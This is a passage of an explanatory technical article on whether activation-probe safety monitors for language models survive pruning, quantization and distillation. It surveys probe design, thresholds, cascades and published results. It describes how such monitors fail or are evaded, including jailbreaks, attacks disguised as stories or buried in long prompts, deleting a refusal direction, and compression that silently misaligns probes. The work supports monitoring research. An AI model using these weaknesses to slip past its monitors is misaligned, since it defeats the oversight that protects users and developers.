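# Robustness of runtime safety monitors to model pruning and distillation

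## Activation monitors and model compression: the basics

An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads a neural network's internal activations while the network runs, and scores the input or output for a safety property such as harmful intent or deception. Model compression reduces the memory and computation a trained network needs, mainly through pruning, quantization and distillation. Compression matters for monitoring when a developer fits a monitor on a full-size model and then releases a compressed version, because developers judge compressed models mostly by their outputs rather than by the activations the monitor reads.

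Suppose a developer wants to flag harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's open-weight language model with eight billion weights. The developer uses the method from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, in which Tsatsos (2026) ran 450 safe and unsafe prompts through the model, recorded the activations at one layer and trained a linear classifier on them. On types of prompt absent from its training data, the classifier ranked an unsafe prompt above a safe one about 91% of the time. The developer then compresses the model for release by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, and the compressed model passes its benchmarks. When von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compressed Llama 3.1 8B this way in *UniComp*, using a common method called AWQ, its score on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU went from 61.4 to 61.2. The developer releases the compressed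 model with the original classifier, without testing the classifier again.

An activation monitor may still work after its model is compressed, but a developer who has measured only the compressed model's benchmark performance has no evidence either way. Across seven compression techniques and more than 40 datasets, von Rad and colleagues found that retained performance does not indicate preserved safety, fairness or privacy. Those are properties of the model's output. The accuracy of a classifier on the model's activations is even less directly related to benchmark performance.

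### Layers, activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The weights are the numbers set by training, and the activations are the numbers the model computes for each input. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and a width, or hidden size, of 4,096, which is the number of entries in the main activation vector for each token.

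That main vector is the residual stream. Each block adds its output to a running sum, which the next block reads. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define the residual-stream vector after layer ℓ as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block up to and including that layer:

x_ℓ = embedding + Σ (attention output of layer k + feed-forward output of layer k), for all k up to ℓ

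Because all blocks write into the same sum, the stream has the same width at every depth.

A probe is the usual form of activation monitor, and most probes are linear. (Some monitors instead score the features of a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary that splits activations into many rarely active parts.) A linear probe takes the activation vector x at one layer and computes

score = w·x + b

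where w is a list of weights as long as x, the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up, and b is a fixed offset. Logistic regression on labelled examples supplies w and b. The token position is a design choice: Tsatsos averages x over the last eight tokens of the prompt, while Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, takes the last token alone. Geometrically, w is a direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the score depends only on how far x lies along it. An activation can move a long way at right angles to w without changing the score at all. A related direction needs no classifier training: the safety direction, which runs from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one.

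### Thresholds, AUC and recall

The monitor raises an alarm when its score exceeds a threshold. For logistic regression, the default threshold is zero, where the estimated probability of "unsafe" is one half, but an operator who can tolerate few false alarms will set it higher.

Researchers usually report AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. AUC is the probability that a random positive case, here a harmful request, scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the scores are ranked. If compression raised every score by two units, the AUC would stay the same, but a monitor that kept its old threshold would start flagging a great deal of harmless traffic.

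Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to what an operator experiences. The operator decides what share of harmless requests the monitor may flag, say 1%, sets the threshold to match, and measures the share of dangerous requests the monitor catches. Even 1% is a lot for a busy service, because a million harmless requests produce 10,000 false alarms.

Recall at a 1% false-positive rate can fall much more than AUC. If harmless and harmful scores follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, and their means are d′ standard deviations apart, then AUC = Φ(d′/√2), as Tsatsos derives, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUC of 0.95 corresponds to a d′ of 2.33. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is also 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless mean, so the monitor catches half the harmful requests. At an AUC of 0.90 it catches about 30%, a drop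 of two fifths. Duan measured a similar gap over a set of quantization and fine-tuning updates to two open models, with a median loss for harmfulness probes of 0.024 in AUC and 0.10 in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Pruning and quantization

Pruning sets weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. The simplest version, magnitude pruning, zeroes the weights with the smallest absolute values, and the share zeroed is called the sparsity. It works poorly on language models. In *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity cut the 7B LLaMA model's mean accuracy on seven tasks from 60.0% to 46.9%. With their own method, Wanda, the mean accuracy was 54.2%. Wanda is activation-aware, meaning that it also considers the typical size of the inputs to each weight. Both methods are unstructured,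 so the zeros may fall anywhere and the weight matrices keep their shape. In the semi-structured 2:4 pattern, at most two of every four neighbouring weights stay non-zero, which lets some Nvidia chips run the model faster.

Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads, residual-stream channels or layers, which changes the model's shape. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) cut Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size in two ways. Their width-pruned model keeps all 32 layers but narrows the residual stream from 4,096 entries to 3,072. Their depth-pruned model keeps the width but drops 16 consecutive layers. Because narrowing the residual stream affects every layer, *UltraBERT* (2026), which describes a family of pruned text encoders, sums each channel's importance over all layers before choosing which channels to keep. It ranks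 heads and neurons layer by layer.

Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. In the symmetric form that Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, set out, N-bit quantization rounds each number to the nearest multiple of a step size α:

quantized value = α · round(value / α), with α = (largest absolute value) / (2^(N−1) − 1)

With 4 bits the divisor is 7, so if the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the step is 0.1 and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3. If one outlier in the group reaches 7, the step grows to 1 and the same 0.26 becomes 0. Much of the engineering in this area goes into limiting the effect of such outliers. Some methods round only the weights, while others also round the activations, which may make the numbers a probe receives coarser.

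### Distillation, in two senses, and LoRA

Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. In the classic version the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write the training loss as

loss = (1 − α) · cross-entropy + α · KL divergence

where α is now a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the step size above. The cross-entropy term is ordinary language-model training: it is the average of −log p(next token), so it falls as the student gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The KL divergence compares the teacher's distribution q with the student's distribution p over the whole vocabulary, KL(q‖p) = Σ q·log(q/p), and reaches zero only when they match. It therefore also teaches the student which wrong answers the teacher finds nearly right.

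Researchers choose different values of α. Lu and Liu generally got worse results from α = 1 than from a mixture when pretraining models from scratch. Sreenivas and colleagues dropped the cross-entropy term when retraining their pruned models. *Ministral 3* (2026), a technical report from the French company Mistral, describes the same choice for a family of 3B, 8B and 14B models that Mistral made by repeatedly pruning and distilling a 24B parent. The 14B base model scores 79.4 on MMLU, compared with the parent's 81.0.

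For any α, the loss contains only outputs, so no term directly requires the student's internal activations to resemble the teacher's. Some variants match internal features, but the Nvidia and Mistral recipes just described do not. People often infer that a student that scores like its teacher on the main metric must also have kept the teacher's other relevant capabilities. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, calls this the "retention assumption" and objects on logical grounds that equal scores on one observable do not constrain anything outside it, including internal representations.

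"Distillation" can also mean fine-tuning an existing model on text written by a larger one. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and other models on about 800,000 samples curated with its much larger reasoning model, R1. The student is trained on the text without the teacher's probabilities, which is the case α = 0 in the formula above, with teacher-written text as the corpus. It keeps the width, layers and tokenizer of the model it started from, so this is compression only in the sense that a small model acquires some of a large one's skill. That the student doesn't shrink matters a great deal for probes, because a result on R1-Distill models is evidence about heavy fine-tuning and only weak evidence about a student with half the layers.

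Developers often combine compression with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a correction, the product of two thin matrices B and A, so the adapted matrix is W + BA. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the rank in Duan's experiments, B and A together hold about 131,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. The operator can keep the correction separate at run time or merge it into W. QLoRA trains the correction on top of a quantized model. LoRA does not compress a model by itself, but if a developer quantizes a model and then adapts it, either change could be the reason a probe gets worse.

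### When a probe can be carried over

The first condition for reusing a probe is that the lists w and x have the same length, because the probe computes w·x + b. A narrower student therefore needs a new probe. For example, a probe with 4,096 weights cannot score the 3,072-entry stream of the width-pruned Llama, and the software will normally stop with an error. Deleting the 1,024 weights for the missing channels would make the arithmetic run, but those channels may have carried part of the signal, and the pruned model was then retrained on 94 billion tokens. In *Ministral 3*, there are no matching weights to delete, because the method first rotates the stream to its directions of greatest variance and keeps the leading ones, so no remaining entry corresponds to a single old one.

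The second condition is that the monitor reads the matching layer. Duan studies only updates that preserve the architecture, so that layer indices stay aligned. Removing layers breaks this alignment, and may do so without causing an error because the widths still match. If a developer drops layers 10 to 13, for example, the output of the old layer 20 appears at position 16, and a monitor that still reads position 20 receives the output of the old layer 24. In the depth-pruned Llama, the monitored layer was removed entirely. Tsatsos's fixed layer for the 8B model was layer 17, which was in the block that Sreenivas and colleagues removed.

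Equal width and a matching layer still do not guarantee that the coordinates mean the same thing. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (Han, 2026) shows in a few lines of code that multiplying a hidden vector by a rotation matrix, and the weights that read it by the inverse rotation, changes every stored number but leaves the output identical. Some quantization methods do this to spread outliers over many coordinates. Liu and colleagues rotate the whole residual stream and fold the rotation into the weights, which leaves the full-precision outputs intact, and *PrismQuant* (2026) uses the same kind of folded-in rotation. A probe from before the rotation would still run, but its scores would come from the wrong coordinates. If the rotation R is known, replacing the probe's weights w with Rᵀw corrects it exactly for the new activations xR.

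Separately trained models differ in a similar way, but there is no record of the rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine training runs of one small research architecture, Pythia-70m, and found that their residual streams were oriented roughly at random relative to one another. There is therefore no reason to expect a frozen probe to work on a student trained from random weights, even if the student has the same width and depth as its teacher. Pruned, quantized and fine-tuned models start from the parent's weights, so they may keep its coordinates.

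| Change to the model | Width | Layer positions | Does the old probe run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured pruning | same | same | yes |
| Quantization without rotation | same | same | yes |
| Quantization with a folded-in rotation | same | same | yes, on the wrong coordinates |
| LoRA, or fine-tuning on a teacher's text | same | same | yes |
| Layer removal | same | shifted | yes, if the layer survives and the index is corrected |
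| Width pruning | smaller | same, unless layers go too | no |
| New student of another shape | usually different | no fixed match | no |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the probe produces a number, and testing is needed to tell whether that number is useful.

When the two models' shapes differ, a probe can still be transferred by mapping one model's activations to the other's. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of models from three different families, using unlabeled neutral text, and used it to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target's own probe had an AUC of 0.90, a transferred probe that kept 85% would have an AUC of 0.84. This is useful, but someone has to fit and check a map for each pair of models.

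### Drift, erasure and absence

A frozen probe is trained on the original model and applied unchanged to the modified one. A refitted probe is trained from scratch on the modified model's activations. Testing both separates two kinds of damage that look the same when only the frozen probe is tested.

An example with two-coordinate activations shows the difference between drift and erasure. Harmless requests scatter around (0, 0) and harmful ones around (2, 0), each with a spread of 1, and the probe, which reads the first coordinate, has an AUC of 0.92. In drift, the distinction is still present in the activations, but the frozen probe no longer lines up with it. If a modification rotates the harmful cloud around the origin, the frozen probe's AUC falls to 0.89 after 30 degrees and to chance after 90 degrees, when the cloud is at (0, 2). A probe refitted at that point reads the second coordinate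 and recovers the full 0.92. In erasure, the distinction itself weakens. If the harmful cloud instead moves inward to (0.2, 0), the frozen probe's AUC falls to 0.56, and refitting does not help because no other direction separates the clouds any better.

Developers can address drift by training a new probe or correcting the old one, both of which take fairly little effort. After erasure, they must look for the signal at another layer, use another kind of monitor or compress the model less. Some cases involve both drift and erasure, and refitting the probe then recovers only part of the lost performance. Duan retrained probes after a model update in 42 cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the typical loss was almost entirely due to drift. However, Duan did not test pruning or the training of smaller student models.

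Neither result is conclusive. A linear probe at one layer misses information that the model encodes non-linearly or spreads over several layers, so the model may still encode the signal even if a refit fails. A successful refit may have found a different cue, such as alarming vocabulary, that happens to predict the same labels. Still, the comparison takes little effort. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which concerns experiments that deliberately delete a direction from a model's activations, recommends fitting one new probe before drawing any conclusion from the deletion. It also recommends checking that the probe and the change to the model act on the same internal quantity, which applies equally to compressed models.

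Drift and erasure affect monitors that still produce scores, but a monitor may also have stopped running, for instance because the release version of the software no longer passes it any activations. This failure does not show in the model's answers, because a probe that only raises alarms does not affect the text. It also does not show in an AUC measured on the researchers' own copy of the model. An operator who sees few alarms may be unable to tell whether the monitor is not running, the monitor is reading the activations badly, or there were no harmful requests. Refitting can fix only a bad read-out. Operators can detect a missing monitor by sending a known harmful request through the deployed system and checking for a score.

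## How activation monitors are built for deployed models

AI companies now run activation monitors on live traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that screens every exchange with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier. This system uses about 1% extra compute. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also deploying probes against cyber misuse. According to Cyber Security News, six such probes were introduced with Claude Opus 4.6. The security company NeuralTrust describes a similar two-stage system in the later Claude Opus 5. OpenAI wrote in its 2026 system card (safety report) for the GPT-5.6 models that it serves two of them, Sol and Terra, with activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer during generation.

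Three papers describe the design in enough detail to follow step by step. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google used the findings when it put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's weapons probe. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B to detect conversations in which the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as those involving medical advice.

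### The property and the labelled examples

A developer starts by choosing a property to detect and collecting text with and without it. Cyberattack requests are a hard case because they resemble ordinary security work. Kramár and colleagues trained on 3,175 prompts, 1,928 of them short attack requests, and tested for false alarms on similar but harmless requests, such as one to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their training data. When asked directly for high- and low-stakes examples, GPT-4o relied on a few telltale words, so they had it invent situations first and then write the queries. They then discarded ambiguous examples and those that a word-counting classifier could sort by words like "minor" or "trivial".

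A probe can learn the wrong thing even before the model is compressed. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on last-token activations from the last layer, using one public set of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier was 99.5% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two sets. But it caught only 29% of the prompts in HarmBench, a new harmful set, and flagged 14% of those in a new harmless set. Moving the threshold would not fix this, because the classifier separates the new harmful and harmless prompts so weakly.

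Wang and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by replacing the harmful content in prompts with something innocent and keeping the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier labeled only 20.6% of these harmless prompts correctly. Accuracy rose to 96% when GPT-4o rephrased them, which showed that the classifier had largely learned how the harmful prompts were phrased. It had also learned trigger words. False-alarm rates ranged from 40% to 80% on a set of safe questions like "How to kill a Python process".

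Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness is inherent in probing. That seems too strong, because their training sets contained few harmless prompts written in the style of harmful ones, and the probes that McKenzie and colleagues trained on filtered data generalized to six unfamiliar datasets. But one of these probes rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its rating when the word "emergency" was removed. A developer who retests such a probe after compression may be measuring whether it still responds to particular words.

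Developers can reuse labelled text after compressing a model, but not the activations they recorded from it. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving activations to disk, because this makes it much faster to try out new probe designs. The saved activations come from a single version of the model, and a probe trained on them relies on the deployed model producing the same activations for the same text.

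### The layer

McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and scoring on the rest, in rotation. Layer 30 scored slightly better in a later run, so the exact choice mattered little. Kramár and colleagues took a layer halfway through the model. High accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to choosing a layer. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has done very little processing, and it reached 97.9% accuracy but caught only 23% of the attacks in a new dataset.

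Anthropic's probe is a linear classifier that Cunningham and colleagues trained on the activation vectors from every layer of Claude, joined into one long vector. They tested it on about 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, in which people had tried to get around the model's safeguards. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the all-layer probe, and more succeeded against probes that used fewer layers. The extra layers add almost no computation at run time. By the paper's estimate, an all-layer probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs well under a million arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

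Removing a layer from the model would affect the two designs differently. A single-layer probe reads from a fixed layer index and may keep producing scores even when that index no longer points to the intended layer. An all-layer probe expects a fixed number of layers, so removing one makes the joined vector too short for the probe's weights. The software should then stop with an error, which is easier to notice.

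Both designs also depend on the scale of the activations. McKenzie and colleagues read the residual stream before the model normalizes it. Each block of a model like Llama rescales the stream to a standard size before using it. A conversion step could therefore multiply the whole stream, including what the blocks add to it, by 0.8 without changing the model's output. The probe's w·x would shrink by a fifth, while its offset and threshold would stay the same.

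### Pooling over tokens

The monitor has to turn the activation vectors of all the tokens into one score. McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of doing this. The simplest takes the score of the final token, and others take the mean or the maximum over all tokens. A compromise averages the scores in a short sliding window and takes the highest average. The remaining two are weighted averages, in which some tokens count for more. In the softmax version the weights come from the token scores themselves, and in the attention version the probe learns them separately:

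score = Σ a_j · (v·x_j), with a_j = exp(q·x_j) / Σ exp(q·x_k)

Here x_j is the activation vector of token j, v is the direction that measures the property, and q is a second learned direction that sets how much each token counts.

Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains ten harmful tokens in a row that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. The final-token score is −1 and the mean is −0.94, so both methods miss the request at a threshold of zero. The maximum and the best ten-token window both give 5, so they catch it. If a harmless prompt has a single stray token at 5 and the rest at −1, the maximum is again 5 and raises a false alarm, but the best window averages only −0.4.

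In the high-stakes experiments, the final-token probe did consistently badly, while the attention, softmax and mean probes did best. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that evidence of high stakes is often spread over the whole conversation. The final token's activations contain only what the model has carried forward to predict the next word, which may not require assessing the stakes. This matters for the evidence on compression because some of the studies, including Duan's, use final-token probes.

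Very long prompts are even harder to monitor. Kramár and colleagues hid attack requests among code repositories in prompts of up to about a million tokens. The mean probe missed 99% of them and an ordinary attention probe missed 88%, because the harmless tokens diluted the signal. One probe that took the maximum caught every attack but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. They selected the rolling-attention probe, which computes attention-weighted averages within ten-token windows and takes the highest. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, despite being trained only on short prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost.

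The table gives error rates for three of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to act as a monitor. The researchers set the probes' thresholds on separate validation data.

| Test set | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Rolling-attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
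| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall figures for the best probes and the language models have wide, overlapping error bars, so the small gaps between them are weak evidence of a real difference. The gaps on individual rows are more informative. Every method misses a substantial share of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories.

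Anthropic's probe has to produce a score while Claude is still writing. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the token scores with a 16-token sliding average in training and a running average in deployment, which needs only one stored number. Their labels apply to whole exchanges, which causes a problem. If a harmful and a harmless exchange begin with the same sentences, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a 50% estimate of harm for that shared opening. They therefore weight the loss at each position t by the smoothed score z_t:

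loss = Σ w_t · cross-entropy(label, σ(z_t)), with w_t proportional to exp(z_t / τ)

The function σ turns a score into a probability, and τ sets how sharply the weighting favours high scores. Positions where the probe already predicts "harmless" get little weight, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless with little penalty. Attacks succeeded most often when the researchers used neither the smoothing nor the weighting.

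All of these methods assume that the tokenizer and prompt template stay fixed. A final-token probe is the most sensitive to template changes, since one extra formatting token at the end changes what it reads. Attention weights also depend on the scale of q·x. If one token's q·x exceeds another's by 4, the first token gets about 55 times the weight of the second. If compression halves that gap, it gets only about 7 times the weight.

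### The classifier

The classifier can come before or after pooling and need not be linear. The attention probes of Kramár and colleagues first pass each token through a small neural network with two layers of 100 units, then through ten attention heads, each with its own q and v. The researchers trained every design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to try about 2,500 designs. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, practically the same as the hand-made probe's 2.64%.

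These results probably understate how well a linear classifier can perform. On 12 public datasets, linear probes trained with the same set-up had a median AUC of about 0.81, while logistic regression in earlier work reached about 0.95. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings tuned for much larger probes.

Developers can also build monitors that reuse more of the model than a probe does. In 2025, Anthropic tested both linear probes and partly fine-tuned models as monitors. Its best method added one layer's worth of compute and slightly outperformed a separate classifier that increased compute by about 25%.

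A linear probe relies on one direction keeping its meaning after the model is pruned or distilled. A ten-head probe relies on many directions and on the cut-offs inside its small network, so it could be more fragile, because more parts have to keep matching the model's activations. It could also be sturdier, because one head may still work when another fails. Experiments on linear probes alone can't show which is true.

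### The threshold

The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimizes a weighted error on validation data:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the rolling-attention probe missed 16.7% of short attacks and falsely flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts. With a weight of 5, it missed 8.6% and falsely flagged 0.7%. Anthropic's researchers instead fix the false-alarm rate, and for their comparisons they set each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

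A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many cases when its false-positive rate must be kept low. The high-stakes probes had a mean AUC above 0.91 across six test sets, ranging from medical dialogues to software tool calls. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

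A fixed threshold keeps the same error rates only if the score distributions for harmless and harmful inputs stay the same. Consider a probe with normally distributed scores, an AUC of 0.95, and a threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate. If compression lowers every score by half a standard deviation, the AUC doesn't change, but the probe catches 31% of harmful requests at that threshold instead of 50%. The false-positive rate also falls to about 0.2%, so an operator who tracks only false positives would think the probe had improved.

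### Cascades and their cost

Probes need little compute but make many mistakes at strict thresholds, so developers use them to decide which cases to send to a language-model monitor, which needs far more. For Llama 3.3 70B, an attention probe needs about 2 × 8,192 = 16,384 operations per token, while a separate 8-billion-parameter monitor needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many. The high-stakes probes performed about as well as monitors of that size. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to obtain the activations, which is fair only when the model is already running to answer the user and the serving software gives the probe access to them.

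The published cascades differ in which cases they pass on:

- Kramár and colleagues use two cut-offs. Prompts below the lower one pass, prompts above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judges those in between. Sending fewer than 10% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost.
- Anthropic's system has one cut-off. Exchanges above it go to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.
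- McKenzie and colleagues send on a fixed share of cases, those whose probe scores lie closest to the median, and average the two monitors' scores. This often matched a language-model monitor alone at a half to a third of its cost.

Anthropic tested its cascade on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where the system scores requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a single language-model classifier on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also found a weaker correlation between the scores of the probe and an external classifier than between the scores of two external classifiers. The probe and the classifier therefore tend to make different mistakes, which is why combining them helps.

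The second stage can correct a false alarm from the probe, but it never receives attacks that the probe scored too low. If compression lowers the scores, Anthropic's design would escalate fewer exchanges and cost less to run, but more attacks would get through. Its 0.55 and 0.45 weights also depend on the scores keeping the same scale. If the probe's scores shrink by half, the probe has less influence on the decision. Routing by distance from the median is less sensitive to a uniform shift, because the same cases still go to the second monitor. However, because this routing is relative, the share of escalated cases would stay constant even if the probe's scores had become random.

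### Activation-pattern monitors for perception networks

Unlike probes, an older family of monitors needs no labelled examples of the danger. These monitors were developed for perception networks, such as those that recognize traffic signs. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes the basic method. After training, the developer runs the training images through the network and records which neurons in one layer are on or off for each class. At run time, the monitor flags an image if its pattern is not among those recorded for the predicted class. Users can set a tolerance so that the monitor also accepts patterns close to the recorded ones. The method stores the patterns in binary decision diagrams, a compact format that becomes impractical beyond about 200 neurons, so for large layers the developer monitors only the neurons that matter most to the classification. The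 2018 experiments used handwritten digits and German traffic signs.

Later work generalized the method. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020), "on" can mean either a positive value or a value above the neuron's average. The overview *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a variant that records an upper or lower bound for selected neurons and raises an alarm when too many of them fall outside their bounds. The overview notes that the methods give little guidance on which layer to monitor.

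These monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, which are not necessarily dangerous. They assume that each neuron keeps its identity and its usual range. If pruning leaves a monitored neuron permanently off, no input can exactly match a recorded pattern in which that neuron is on. If the monitor tolerates only small mismatches, it will probably raise many alarms, which an operator would notice sooner than attacks missed by a probe.

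### What each design choice assumes

| Design choice | What must stay fixed | Possible result if it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | the activations a given text produces | the probe no longer fits the model |
| One layer | layer index, width and activation scale | plausible scores from the wrong stage of processing |
| All layers | number, order and width of layers | usually a software error |
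| Final-token pooling | prompt template and last token position | scores from an uninformative token |
| Attention pooling | the q directions and their scale | weight spreads to irrelevant tokens |
| Linear classifier | one direction | harmful and harmless scores overlap |
| Threshold | distribution of scores | more missed attacks or more false alarms |
| Cascade | scores near the cut-offs, and their scale | attacks never reach the second monitor |
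| Activation patterns | identity and range of each neuron | many false alarms |

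## Why compression might remove or move what a monitor reads

Compression could erase the signal that a monitor reads, because that signal contributes little to the outputs on which developers judge the compressed model. It could also cause drift by moving the signal to another direction, layer or scale. We can infer from how compression works that both are possible and how each would harm the monitor, but we can only learn how often they happen from experiments.

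### The redundancy argument

The argument for expecting erasure runs as follows:

1. Compression preserves what its training objective or calibration data reward. (Calibration data are sample texts that a method runs through the model to decide what to cut or round.)
2. A feature that a monitor reads may contribute little to the model's outputs on those texts.
3. Compression may therefore discard the feature without any visible loss of quality.

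The first premise is hard to dispute, and for distillation it is the point that Wang makes against the retention assumption.

The second premise is plausible because large models contain much that ordinary tasks don't need. When Sun and colleagues used Wanda to zero half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-2-70B, the model's mean accuracy on seven tasks fell only from 67.08% to 67.03%. The result doesn't show whether any of the zeroed weights carried a safety signal.

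Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, give a more specific reason to expect losses in narrow students. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that each feature is rarely active. If s is the share of the time that a typical feature is inactive, they estimate the number of features per dimension as

g = 1 / ((1 − s) · ln(1 / (1 − s)))

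A sparse autoencoder trained on one layer of Pythia-410M, a small research model, yielded 28,665 features with s of about 0.992, which gives g ≈ 27. By this formula, a student of width 128 has room for 3,446 of those features and must drop the other 25,219.

Their theory assumes that the student drops the least important features first, and they measure importance by a feature's average squared activation. By this measure, a rare feature can rank below a common one even if it fires more strongly. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 with strength 5 has an importance of 0.0025, while one that fires on one token in 100 with strength 1 has an importance of 0.01. A feature specific to nerve-agent synthesis, for example, would be very rare in ordinary text. Whether rare features really disappear first has to be tested.

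### The reply

One objection to the second premise is that a model which refuses harmful requests must use some internal signal to do so, and losing that signal would change its answers. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which they pruned to 50% sparsity or quantized. In each compressed model they computed a new refusal direction r, scaled to length one, and then deleted it from every activation x:

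x′ = x − r(r·x)

The models then complied with many more harmful requests. When the researchers instead added the direction to activations from harmless prompts, the models refused those prompts. A single direction therefore still controlled refusal after every kind of compression they tested.

This is good evidence that compression doesn't completely erase refusal, but weaker evidence that a monitor built before compression would still work, because Chhabra and Khalili recomputed the direction each time. In four of the five pruned models, the most effective direction came from a different token position than before pruning. The direction can also survive while the model refuses less reliably. After magnitude pruning, Llama 2 complied with 60% of plain harmful requests, up from 16%.

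A second objection is that a broad property draws on so many features and weights that compression is unlikely to remove them all. Sarkar and Deka trained new probes on their students for six concepts, including whether a text was French, legal or medical. Even in the student of width 128, each probe's accuracy was at most 2.4 percentage points below the teacher's. They explain that hundreds of features support each concept, and enough of the important ones remain.

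But these concepts are an easy case. Knowing that a text is French helps a model predict the next word, so the training objective rewards it directly. A model might represent that a conversation is high-stakes, or that its own answer is misleading, without this changing many of its predictions. The objection about refusal is also incomplete, because a developer who calibrates on ordinary web text gives the compression method few examples of refusals. A signal can therefore matter a great deal to the model's refusals and still count for little during compression.

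### How Wanda chooses which weights to cut

Wanda shows how this can happen to a single weight. For the weight W_ij, which connects input j to output i, Sun and colleagues compute

score = |W_ij| · ‖X_j‖

where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all calibration tokens. They calibrated on 128 sequences of web text. Wanda compares the weights that feed the same output and zeroes those with the lowest scores.

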